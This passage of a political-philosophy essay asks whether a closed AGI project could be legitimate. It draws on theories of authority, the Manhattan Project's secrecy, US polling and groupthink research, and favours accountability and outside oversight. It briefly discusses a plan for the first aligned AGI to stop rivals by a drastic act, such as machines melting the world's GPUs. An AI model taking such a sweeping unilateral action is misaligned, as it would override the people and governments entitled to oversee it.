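Such a project therefore has no right to settle everyone's future. Authorisation comes before a decision, when people or their representatives agree that somebody may make it, and accountability comes afterwards. According to Buchanan and Keohane, accountability consists of standards that the decision-makers must meet, information about whether they have met them, and the ability to penalise them if they have not.

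### Whether a developer rules or only sells

Defenders of a private project can argue that it has no political authority, because a developer only makes a product. The inventors of the printing press and the contraceptive pill changed how billions of people live, but few people think they needed a mandate. On this view, the objection fails because affecting people is different from ruling them. Defenders can hold that the state should regulate AGI and customers should decide whether to use it.

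This is a good defense of today's companies. An article in War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies with a president who can order a nuclear launch, but notes that a released model does harm less directly, through how people use it. The companies make rules and close the accounts of customers who break them. But a customer who dislikes the rules can usually find another supplier, so the rules are more like a shop's conditions of sale than laws.

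The reply fails for a project that stops others from building AGI. Buchanan and Keohane say an institution rules when it issues rules and tries to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience. By that test, the operators in Yudkowsky's scenario would rule every other developer. A project that has no rivals but doesn't forbid them falls between these two cases. Its conditions of sale become more like laws as living or doing business without AGI becomes harder.

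### Authority without a vote

The premise that authority needs authorisation is more controversial than it looks. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a patient who wants to recover has a reason to take the right dose, and she will probably do so more reliably by following a pharmacist's instructions than by working it out alone. On Raz's account, this would normally justify the pharmacist's authority over her dose, even though she didn't elect the pharmacist.

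Raz's view could justify giving an AGI project considerable authority over developers. Every developer already has a reason not to build a system that might kill everyone. If an expert project can tell which systems are dangerous much better than developers can, they would follow that reason better by obeying the project. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, defends a related view of international law, that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from a free and fair agreement.

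Raz's argument justifies authority only where the experts do better than people deciding for themselves. Knowing that a training run is dangerous doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether people may copy their minds into computers, yet Yudkowsky expected the same operators to have a veto over both. Raz also allowed that on some matters, such as whom to marry, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. The shape of a civilisation's future may be another such matter.

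Secrecy is a further problem because people need some evidence that an expert is reliable before they have reason to defer to him. A pharmacist has a licence and a record that others can check. A closed project may be just as competent, but it would be asking people to defer to it while withholding much of the evidence.

Raz and Lefkowitz therefore show that the premise is too strong if it requires everyone affected to vote. A project would still need to be accountable, because outsiders need a way to find out whether its results justify its authority.

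### The plea of emergency

Emergencies are another exception. A passer-by who sees a child drowning doesn't wait for permission to use somebody else's boat. If a careless developer might destroy the world next month, a project able to prevent it could reasonably act first and explain later.

Legal emergency powers usually come with limits. In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint someone else as dictator to deal with a crisis, normally for six months at most, and the dictator was expected to step down once he had finished the task. A closed AGI project would probably declare its own emergency, on evidence that only its staff had seen. MIRI's plan limited the task but set no date for finishing it.

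There was warning of this emergency. Yudkowsky set out his requirements in 2017, so there have been at least nine years to ask legislatures what a project may do in a crisis. They might have refused or failed to understand. That would be a reason to act without them if disaster were imminent, but not a reason to plan from the start never to ask them.

### Two projects with the same result

To see whether authorisation matters apart from results, imagine two projects. Each builds safe AGI, uses it to stop the development of dangerous systems, cures several diseases, and then hands control to an elected body. Ten years later, everyone is as well off under one project as they would have been under the other. A legislature set up the authorised project after a public debate and could have closed it at any time. The founders of the unauthorised project told nobody and would have ignored an order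 to stop.

Many people would think that the unauthorised founders had wronged them even if the project turned out well, much as a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. The patient can be glad that she is well and still object that the decision was hers. A defender could answer that surgeons rightly operate on unconscious patients, and that most of humanity was similarly unaware of the danger. But people could have understood the danger if somebody had explained it.

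The thought experiment also leaves out a practical difference by stipulating that both projects end well. Suppose each project began with a 20% chance of making a terrible mistake, and the legislature would have caught half of the authorised project's mistakes. The authorised project's risk was then 10%, compared with 20% for the other.

A legislature could also cause mistakes, for instance by ordering a careful project to hurry. If its interference added another 10 percentage points of risk, the two projects would have been equally dangerous. Authorisation makes a project safer only if the overseers correct more mistakes than they cause, and Yudkowsky doubted that the politicians he had in mind would do so. The patient's complaint doesn't depend on whether oversight makes the project safer.

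### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word guardianship for rule by a minority that supposedly has superior knowledge and virtue. Plato gave the classic defence of it in the *Republic*. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) tested the idea on decisions about nuclear weapons. He thought the case for guardianship was strongest there, because few decisions were as complicated and none could affect more people.

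A true guardian would need to understand what is morally right, know how to bring it about, and be reliably willing to do so. Dahl argued that nuclear experts did not meet the moral requirement. Whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war, or when it should surrender rather than fight on, is not a technical question. Strategists' training did not make them better than other people at answering such questions, and it might even have dulled their moral sense.

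Technical knowledge is also limited, because becoming an expert in one field means remaining ignorant of many others, and no single science covers everything a government must decide. Experts also rely on assumptions about the world that their science has not tested. When the United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl spoke, the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries return to single-warhead missiles.

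Many decisions also require weighing risks, and Dahl thought experts could lose their advantage there. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain programme, but most chose the gamble when the psychologists described the same programmes in different words. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

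AGI presents similar choices. An alignment researcher may be able to estimate how much a five-year delay would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but she has no special authority to say whether that reduction justifies the deaths from disease that earlier AGI might have prevented.

Dahl's remaining requirement was virtue. He granted that elected governments delegate power to experts, who sometimes abuse it, but argued that under guardianship the people give up power rather than delegate it, and can recover it only by revolution. He added that authoritarian regimes claiming to be guardians had found no satisfactory way to choose suitable rulers or remove unsuitable ones, and that subordinates in these regimes distorted the information they passed upwards.

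Dahl developed the argument in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), where he proposed presuming that each adult is the best judge of their own interests unless someone makes a compelling case otherwise. Anyone who wants to rule as a guardian therefore bears the burden of proving their superiority to the public. Dahl didn't object to taking a doctor's advice or letting a pilot fly the plane, so long as the public kept the final say over what to delegate.

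Dahl's nuclear examples support only part of this conclusion. They show that experts can be badly wrong, but the officials who made these mistakes worked for elected presidents, under at least some political control, so elections did not prevent them. His case for democracy rests more on what happens after a mistake. He thought a bad democracy was a misfortune for its people but a bad authoritarian government was an abomination, so a cautious person would choose democracy even if guardians might sometimes do better.

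Yudkowsky could reply that he is asking only for people who know how to avoid killing everyone, not for philosopher-kings. That reply is partly right, because an engineer who can show that a bridge will collapse should be able to close it without a public vote. But Dahl's objection applies if the engineer also decides where the city may build, for how long and for whose benefit.

### Estlund's objection to expert rule

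David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, concedes more to advocates of expert rule than Dahl does. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people probably know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls moving directly from "she is the expert" to "she is the boss" the expert/boss fallacy.

He thinks the missing element is a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and any proposed group may have biases that nobody has yet identified. University graduates, for example, may know more about politics than other voters but still share the prejudices of their class.

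This objection fits Yudkowsky's proposal closely, since he trusted hardly anyone outside MIRI to lead the work on alignment. Many competent researchers reasonably rejected his analysis, even if he was right. They could accept him as an adviser without accepting that he, or anyone he approved, should make the decisions.

A weakness in Estlund's test is that somebody has to judge which points of view are reasonable. If the views of every developer who denies that AGI is dangerous count as reasonable, no safety rule could pass, but if such views are excluded too easily, the experts can dismiss their critics. Results also matter to Estlund. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because a suitable democratic procedure tends to decide better than chance, and he would not defend a procedure that reliably led to disaster.

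### Whether an elected government could authorise the project

The premise that a closed project has neither authorisation nor accountability is easiest to reject for a national project. Voters elect the legislature that creates the project by law, and ministers or a president answer for it. The War on the Rocks article contrasts this with AI executives, who have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. An American president is elected and can be impeached, and the armed forces can refuse an unlawful order.

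To authorise such a project, a law would have to specify its main powers and give the legislature a way to withdraw them. A law that only funded "research into advanced AI" would not be enough, because voters who approve a research programme haven't thereby approved a monopoly on AGI, much less a body that could forbid people to enhance their own intelligence.

Even a clear law leaves many decisions to officials. Buchanan and Keohane describe how the public's influence weakens along the chain from voters through representatives and ministers to the people who act. In a closed project, most of that chain would be secret, and some important decisions would be about how to train a model, which few legislators understand, so the government could authorise the project and still be unable to hold it to account.

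### People in other countries

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. An American law could therefore authorise a project on behalf of at most one in 25 of the people whose future the project might determine. Any other country would face the same problem, though it would be smaller for China or India.

Governments often harm foreigners without asking them. Raising interest rates, for example, can hurt another country's exporters. Most people do not consider every such decision illegitimate, but a country that permanently decided who could use AGI would affect foreigners almost as much as its own citizens. Buchanan and Keohane regard it as a deep flaw of democracies that a government answers to its own people and not to everyone whose legitimate interests it seriously affects.

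At the least, the project would owe foreigners respect for their basic rights, public reasons for decisions that bind them, and a way to object and expect an answer. If it prevented their countries from building AGI, it would be hard to justify denying them a share of the benefits. Whether it would also owe them votes depends on how much it rules them. A project that only sold AGI abroad would owe foreigners less than one that inspected and closed their laboratories.

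A treaty could give them representation. Belfield thinks his allied project could be more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single country. But a country that signs may not have consented freely. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak countries join the World Trade Organization fully voluntarily, because staying out would cost them so much. A small country that could get AGI only by promising never to build its own would have even less choice.

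Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government without legitimacy has none to pass on, so the signature of an undemocratic government such as China's would not amount to the consent of its people. China's signature might still be well worth having, because it would reduce the risk of war. Voting rules could give member governments more or less real influence, but they could not give a vote to people who are denied one at home.

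### Minds that do not exist yet

Yudkowsky answers the demand for democratic authority by imagining a universe in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights because people on Earth once decided, perhaps by voting, that minds copied into computers were not real people. He thinks this could be much worse than human extinction. He writes that an argument from democratic legitimacy is self-defeating if it ends with "almost all sapient beings not being able to vote".

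To illustrate his percentage, 8 billion people with rights would be 0.1% of a population of 8 trillion. The other 7,992 billion would live under a decision made before they existed. Anyone who values democracy because everyone should have an equal say has to care about this. So a majority vote of those now alive is not enough to make every decision legitimate.

That does not give an unelected project a better right to decide. The future minds would have no vote in the project's command either, and neither would nearly everyone now alive, so moving the decision from 8 billion people to a few dozen makes the exclusion worse. Yudkowsky would answer that his commanders would care about the future minds, whereas voters might not. That makes the commanders guardians of those minds, and Dahl's questions about how to choose and remove guardians apply again.

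Nobody could give a vote in advance to minds that don't exist yet, because the decision affects how many of them will exist and what they will want. For example, permitting copying could create trillions of voters who are glad of it, but who would never exist to object if people forbade it.

Democracies have faced a smaller version of this problem. The voters who chose the conventions that ratified the United States Constitution were mostly white men, and the document protected slavery. Later generations partly repaired this by abolishing slavery, which took a civil war, and by extending the vote. Yudkowsky's reply supports a similar remedy for AGI, with rights that no present majority may take away and as few irreversible decisions as possible until more of those affected can take part. These limits would apply to the project's commanders as much as to the voters.

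### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. They denied that a treaty signed by governments is always enough, but they also rejected the demand for worldwide democracy because the conditions for it do not exist. Their standard is therefore fairly lenient for a closed AGI project.

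*Consent of democratic states.* The institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, though not necessarily all of them. A private project has this consent only if governments give it. A national project has the consent of one government, and an allied project could have that of several. Since the consent must continue, members would need a way to withdraw it, but a project with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them.

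*Minimal moral acceptability* requires that the institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. A well-run closed project could satisfy this. Building something that could kill everyone might seem to violate their physical security, but the project's defenders would say that it reduces a danger that others would create anyway. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources to fulfil it, so a project with AGI would not become illegitimate just because it failed to end poverty.

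*Comparative benefit.* The institution must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a practical alternative would do significantly better. For a centralized AGI project, this depends on the dispute about racing and security. A monopoly would have little claim to rule if governments could make several developers as careful and as secure against theft as a single project, and a much stronger claim if they couldn't.

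A legitimate institution needs *integrity*, meaning that what it does must not differ grossly from what it professes. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the United Nations programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food in the 1990s, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government. An AGI project that governments created for the sake of caution would fail this test if it cut its safety work to stay ahead of China.

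*Openness to criticism.* Outsiders must be able to find out whether the institution meets the other criteria, and to challenge its goals as well as its performance. Reporting to the current overseers isn't enough, since they may be the wrong ones. The World Bank, for example, answered very well to its largest donors but poorly to the people its rules affected, according to Buchanan and Keohane. They rely on journalists, campaigners and other independent groups to check and combine the information an institution publishes.

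A closed project does worst on openness. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car, so the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with the car. The comparison counts less against an AGI project, which also has an honest reason to refuse inspection, since an inspector might leak something dangerous.

Suppose 20 of 100 projects are badly run, and all 20 refuse a full inspection. If only 10% of the 80 good projects also refuse, 20 of the 28 refusals (71%) come from bad projects. If 90% of the good projects refuse for security reasons, only 20 of the 92 refusals (22%) come from bad projects. When secrecy is this common, it gives outsiders little reason to think a project is bad, but it also leaves a good project with little means of proving that it is good.

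Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution that falls short on one or two of their substantive criteria could still be legitimate if there is no practical alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if it has the resources and the will to correct the fault. This exception is the strongest argument their account offers for a closed project. Yudkowsky's forecast, if true, would largely meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because no outsiders could make his project correct its faults. A project that accepted a deadline for ending its secrecy, and a body able to enforce that deadline, would have a much better claim to legitimacy.

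Even so, the standard may be too lenient. Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for institutions that do not try to monopolise force and generally need states' consent for major actions. A project that could disarm every army would need stronger safeguards than the World Trade Organization does.

### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project tested whether an elected government can run a secret project and remain accountable for it. President Roosevelt authorised it, and the Army took charge in 1942. Congress approved most of its roughly $2 billion cost without knowing what the money was for, because the War Department hid the money inside larger requests.

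In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June he and his colleagues briefed four senators. The seven, who included members of both parties, agreed to help pass the funding without a debate. They were about 1% of the 531 members of Congress, and they learned of the project well after the Army had begun building its main factories.

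As a senator, Harry Truman came close to finding out about the Manhattan Project. He led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in 1943 it began asking about a large plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and Truman agreed. He became vice president in January 1945 without learning what the plant was for. Roosevelt died on 12 April, and that evening Stimson told Truman briefly about a new explosive of enormous power. Truman received a full briefing on 25 April, 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

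Oversight came after the war, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The act created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, which the commission had to keep fully informed. Congress had considered an earlier bill that would have given the armed forces more influence, but many of the project's scientists campaigned against it.

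Britain had contributed scientists and research to the atomic bomb project, and in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 the British and American governments had promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. Because of secrecy, most members of Congress did not know this when they voted for an act that cut Britain off from American nuclear information.

Dahl was also dissatisfied with the new arrangements. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren later examined several ideas about what nuclear strategy requires and concluded that none makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* describes how secrecy around French nuclear tests in Polynesia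 made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radiation.

Defenders of a secret AGI project can take some encouragement from the Manhattan Project. An elected president started it, leaders of both parties knew of it before the end, and Congress took control within a year of the war's end. But Congress could do so because the project had no means of resisting, since General Leslie Groves, who ran it, served in an army that obeyed the president. An AGI project that postponed oversight until it had succeeded might by then be powerful enough to resist it.

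### Thompson's dilemma of secrecy

The political theorist Dennis Thompson examined the general problem in his article *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can't hold officials responsible for a policy they don't know about, but some policies that citizens would approve of can't work if everyone knows about them. For example, police would catch few speeding drivers if they announced where every unmarked car would be, but the public can't fully judge the policy without such details.

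Thompson's solution is to keep the details secret but make the rules about secrecy public. Citizens or their representatives can decide openly what officials may conceal, for what reasons and for how long, and who will check. They can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are. Secrecy can't be justified this way when its very existence is secret, because nobody outside has had a chance to consider it.

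The Manhattan Project failed this standard while it was running, because almost no citizens or legislators knew there was anything to ask about. An AGI project could do better. Its computing centres would be hard to hide, and it could publish its purpose, its safety standards, what kinds of information it withholds and when it will release that information, without revealing how to build the model.

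Secrecy and public oversight would still sometimes conflict. If the project discovered that its model was dangerous, telling the public might prompt a rival to attack the project or steal the model, but keeping quiet would prevent voters from demanding a halt. Secrecy rules could require the project to tell a particular committee at once and the public later. The committee would need enough technical help to understand the warning and enough power to stop the project.

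### What Americans tell pollsters

Several polls have asked Americans who should control advanced AI, and the answers vary with the question. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 adults through RAND's national panel in March and April 2025, asking whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices included the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

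The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpret as having no opinion or preferring not to give one, though it could also mean that people distrusted everyone on the list. Among those who did pick a form of control, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership. Although 72% of respondents rated American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten for importance, most did not choose to have the US government run the technology alone.

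Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop superhuman AI, described as far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The companies developing the technology came fourth, although people who knew least about current AI put them first.

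In the same survey, 65% said that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and 64% wanted developers either to hold off until they could prove it safe and controllable or never to build it at all. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the results. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on such systems.

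*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on who should oversee AI in general. Of those voters, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The margin of error was three points, so the top three were practically level. The options did not include an international body or scientists, so the poll can't contradict the Bryson Gillette result.

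The available answers also affect how much restriction people appear to want. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey could support more than one policy, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, while 73% supported heavy regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters had to choose, and they preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% of its 1,007 respondents chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban.

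Americans can want more AI regulation without trusting the government to provide it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Yet CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports widespread scepticism that government policy would ensure appropriate use. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a poll published by ITIF (2026) found that 53% would let AI companies restrict how others use their technology, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Only 29% would make the companies give the military full access. Many Americans evidently do not think an elected government's approval is enough to make a use of AI legitimate.

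These polls roughly measure legitimacy in the sociological sense, which is whether people believe an institution has the right to decide. They can't establish whether it has that right, because a majority can be wrong. A poll also can't authorise anything, because its respondents haven't heard the arguments, they don't have to live with a binding decision, and nobody has to obey them. None of the questions offered a single closed project as a choice or asked how much secrecy people would accept for a lower risk of disaster. All the respondents were in the United States, so the polls give no evidence of what the other 96% of humanity would accept.

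## Groupthink inside a closed project

A project with a clear mandate could still make bad decisions. Critics expect a closed one to be prone to groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced this idea in the early 1970s to explain how intelligent people can make terrible decisions together. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) quotes his description of it as a way of thinking in close-knit groups whose members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action".

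His main example was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy and his advisers had approved the plan assuming that the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, but the mountains were about 80 miles away across swamps. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of the advisers, had objected in writing but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Schlesinger to stop pressing his doubts because the president had made up his mind.

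Janis would call Schlesinger's silence self-censorship and Robert Kennedy a "mindguard", someone who shields the group from unwelcome information. The other symptoms of groupthink he lists are pressure on dissenters, an illusion that everyone agrees, excuses for ignoring warnings, crude stereotypes of opponents, and a belief that the group is morally right and invulnerable. A group with these symptoms considers few alternatives, ignores the risks of its preferred option and makes no plan for failure.

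### Janis's conditions in a closed project

Janis thought that groupthink required a cohesive group and that certain organisational faults and kinds of stress made it more likely. A closed AGI project staffed by people who share Yudkowsky's view of the danger would meet most of Janis's conditions.

| Janis's condition | In a closed AGI project |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Staff share a mission and secrets that they cannot discuss with anyone else |
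| Insulation | Outside experts cannot see the work |
| A leader who promotes a preferred answer | One technical lead has practically unlimited authority over safety measures |
| Similar backgrounds and beliefs | The project hires people who accept its view of the danger |
| No methodical way of deciding | Secrecy does not cause this, and a careful project might have strict procedures |
| An outside threat, with little hope of a better answer than the leader's | Staff fear that a rival will destroy the world first, and know of few ways to prevent it |
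| Low confidence after failures, or because the task is very hard or morally troubling | Nobody has solved alignment, and the project may consider acts that outsiders would condemn |

The feeling of invulnerability is the symptom that fits worst, since these people think AGI may well kill everyone. Their shared error might instead be to conclude too quickly that only a drastic act can save the world. In the discussion beneath his text, Yudkowsky gives an example of how the first safe AGI could stop others from building dangerous ones. It could release tiny self-replicating machines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he has a different act in mind, which would be easier to carry out safely, and that the example lets him tell anyone who is outraged that he doesn't plan to do it. A group considering something so extreme would badly need critics, but outsiders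 can't criticise the plan if they haven't heard it.

### How the theory has fared

Researchers have confirmed only parts of Janis's theory. Tetlock, Peterson and their colleagues (1992) ran the most ambitious test on historical cases, *Assessing political group dynamics*. They used books and articles about ten political decisions, including the seven that Janis had analysed, to rank how well a fixed set of statements described each group. They then compared the rankings with profiles of ideal cases of groupthink and careful deliberation.

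*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that the results matched Janis's classification of five cases as groupthink and two as good decisions. Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany was also classed as groupthink, but President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran was not. The search for agreement was strongly linked to faults of organisation and procedure, but only weakly to cohesion and stress. It was also linked to the symptoms of groupthink and to bad decision-making.

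A weakness of this method is that those books were written by people who knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller point to evidence that people who know a decision ended badly infer that the group's decision process was bad. Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Iranian rescue attempt also failed but did not look like groupthink.

The psychologist Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases in 1989. All of them involved cohesion and an outside threat, so neither could be used to distinguish the good decisions from the bad. The other six conditions he examined were present 21 times of a possible 36 (58%) in the groupthink cases and 5 of 12 (42%) in the good decisions. The difference is small and depends heavily on Watergate, the only case with all six. McCauley thought the best predictors were insulation, a leader who promotes his own view, and members who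 resemble one another.

Laboratory experiments support the condition about leadership most consistently. In a 1977 experiment, student teams had to deal with a personnel crisis at a school. Teams whose leaders had learned to encourage discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pressed their own view. Whether the members already knew one another made no difference. Aldag and Fuller object that such results are true almost by definition, because a leader who discourages discussion will hear fewer ideas.

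Experiments mostly contradict Janis on cohesion. In a 1985 study, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, perhaps because people speak more freely among friends. An analysis of nine experiments found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion might do harm in large groups held together by personal liking rather than commitment to the task. In the only laboratory study of insulation that Esser found, insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis would expect, but they also consulted experts more often.

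Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, reported fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years. They concluded that studies rarely found all of Janis's effects together, that few experiments had produced the bad decisions he predicted, and that none had confirmed his whole chain of causes. They thought it ironic that so many people had accepted a theory about conformity on so little evidence. The evidence had not improved much by 2011, when Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

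Critics of a closed project therefore can't argue that it meets Janis's conditions and so will suffer from groupthink. They have a better case if they drop the claims about team spirit and stress and focus on insulation, similar beliefs and a dominant leader. These three conditions have the best support from the historical cases, and a project built to Yudkowsky's standard would have all of them on purpose.

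### Hiring people who already agree

If 30% of qualified researchers accept the project's view of the danger and the project hires only from that group, its staff will all share that view. Their agreement is not evidence that the view is correct, but it may feel like strong evidence to people who discuss the subject only with one another.

McCauley found two different problems behind the agreement in six groupthink cases. At the Bay of Pigs and in the escalation of the Vietnam War, some advisers went along in public without being convinced. In the other four cases, advisers had come to believe in the decision.

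Suppose ten people review a safety test with a serious flaw, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it. If half of those who notice would speak up, the chance that the group hears about the flaw is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If only one in ten would speak up, the chance falls to about 18%. A project can raise that chance by protecting people who object, but this doesn't help if it has hired ten people who all make the assumption that hides the flaw, because none of them will notice it.

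A project that screens recruits for their beliefs does not necessarily select conformists. *Testing the groupthink model* describes an experiment in which groups of people predisposed to conform were no more likely to fall into groupthink than other groups. Many of those who worry most about AGI have held an unpopular opinion for years, so they may be less conformist than average, but they can still all overlook the same problems.

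Yudkowsky's requirements make this problem worse because they also limit technical judgement essentially to himself and Nate Soares. In 2022 their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote that both men felt their past alignment research had failed because it was producing results too slowly for the time they thought was left. Admitting this in public is the opposite of groupthink. But if a project had given either man practically unlimited authority in 2017, it might have spent years on an approach that he later stopped prioritising, with a staff chosen partly for trusting him.

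Bensinger wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches to alignment, since nobody can know in advance which will work. He also thought that nearly everyone working on the problem full-time relied on unrealistically optimistic assumptions. He may be right on both points, but a project would struggle to hire enough people to try that many approaches if it rejected everyone whose assumptions he considered too optimistic.

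### When agreement is justified

Defenders of screening can answer that agreeing on something true isn't groupthink. Surgeons all accept that germs cause infection, and having one who doubted it would not make an operating theatre safer. Janis defines groupthink by how a group treats evidence and alternatives, so the term doesn't cover people who have examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion. Aldag and Fuller make a similar point, citing the psychologist Charlan Nemeth's argument that moving towards the majority's view is desirable when the majority is right.

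A project could also be worse if its members disputed the danger. Someone who thinks the safety work is pointless may do it carelessly, press for an early launch or tell a friend at another company how the model works. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one such lapse could be fatal, while a careful but narrow-minded team might only miss a better approach.

People who accept the danger can still disagree about almost everything else. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's text, Bensinger argued that an AGI limited to a specific task would be easier to align than one that pursued what humanity would want on fuller reflection. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that the second might well be easier, because "undesirable side effects" are harder to define mathematically than an agent's goals. Yudkowsky disagreed with her, and Bensinger said he wanted to hear more such counter-arguments.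 But this exchange took place on a public website, and under strict closure, researchers outside the project could no longer join one like it.

The defence works for the premise that AGI could kill everyone, but not for the conclusions the project draws from it, such as that secrecy is necessary, that a particular test is good enough, or that the time has come to act. A project could require its staff to take the danger seriously and still look for people who reject its plan. Yudkowsky's standard for command includes a requirement to take the danger seriously, but not one to look for such people.

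### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A project could try to create disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan whatever she really thinks. Nemeth tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent, and describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a compensation case with what seemed to be other participants, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others shared her preference for a low award. In some versions, another argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He used the same arguments in either case.

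Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison with sincere dissent, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. They then tested advocates whose own opinion was known to match the assigned position, known to contradict it, or unknown. A sincere dissenter still stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone playing a role, and that a sincere challenge frees others to think even when the dissenter is wrong.

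Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their view. In a 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group had to combine it to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start succeeded more often, even if nobody had started with the right answer.

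These experiments lasted hours at most and had far lower stakes than an AGI project. They still suggest that a project which screens out disagreement can't easily replace it by assigning someone to disagree. The project would have to hire and keep sincere dissenters, whose colleagues might come to treat them as a nuisance or a security risk.

A red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, has an advantage over a devil's advocate because if it gets past a model's safeguards, managers have to deal with the result whether or not the attackers are sincere. But a red team can test only what the project lets it attack, and showing that a safeguard fails doesn't easily prove that the whole plan is a mistake.

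Janis recommended inviting outside experts to challenge the group. A closed project could do this by giving reviewers security clearance. They would be more independent if another body chose and paid them and the project could not withdraw their access. The clearance requirement might still exclude some of the most useful critics, such as foreigners or people known for publishing what they learn.

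Reviewers would also make the staff accountable, which may itself help. Esser describes a 1991 experiment in which groups that expected to account for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and took fewer risks. A follow-up a year later found similar effects on discussion among men but not women.

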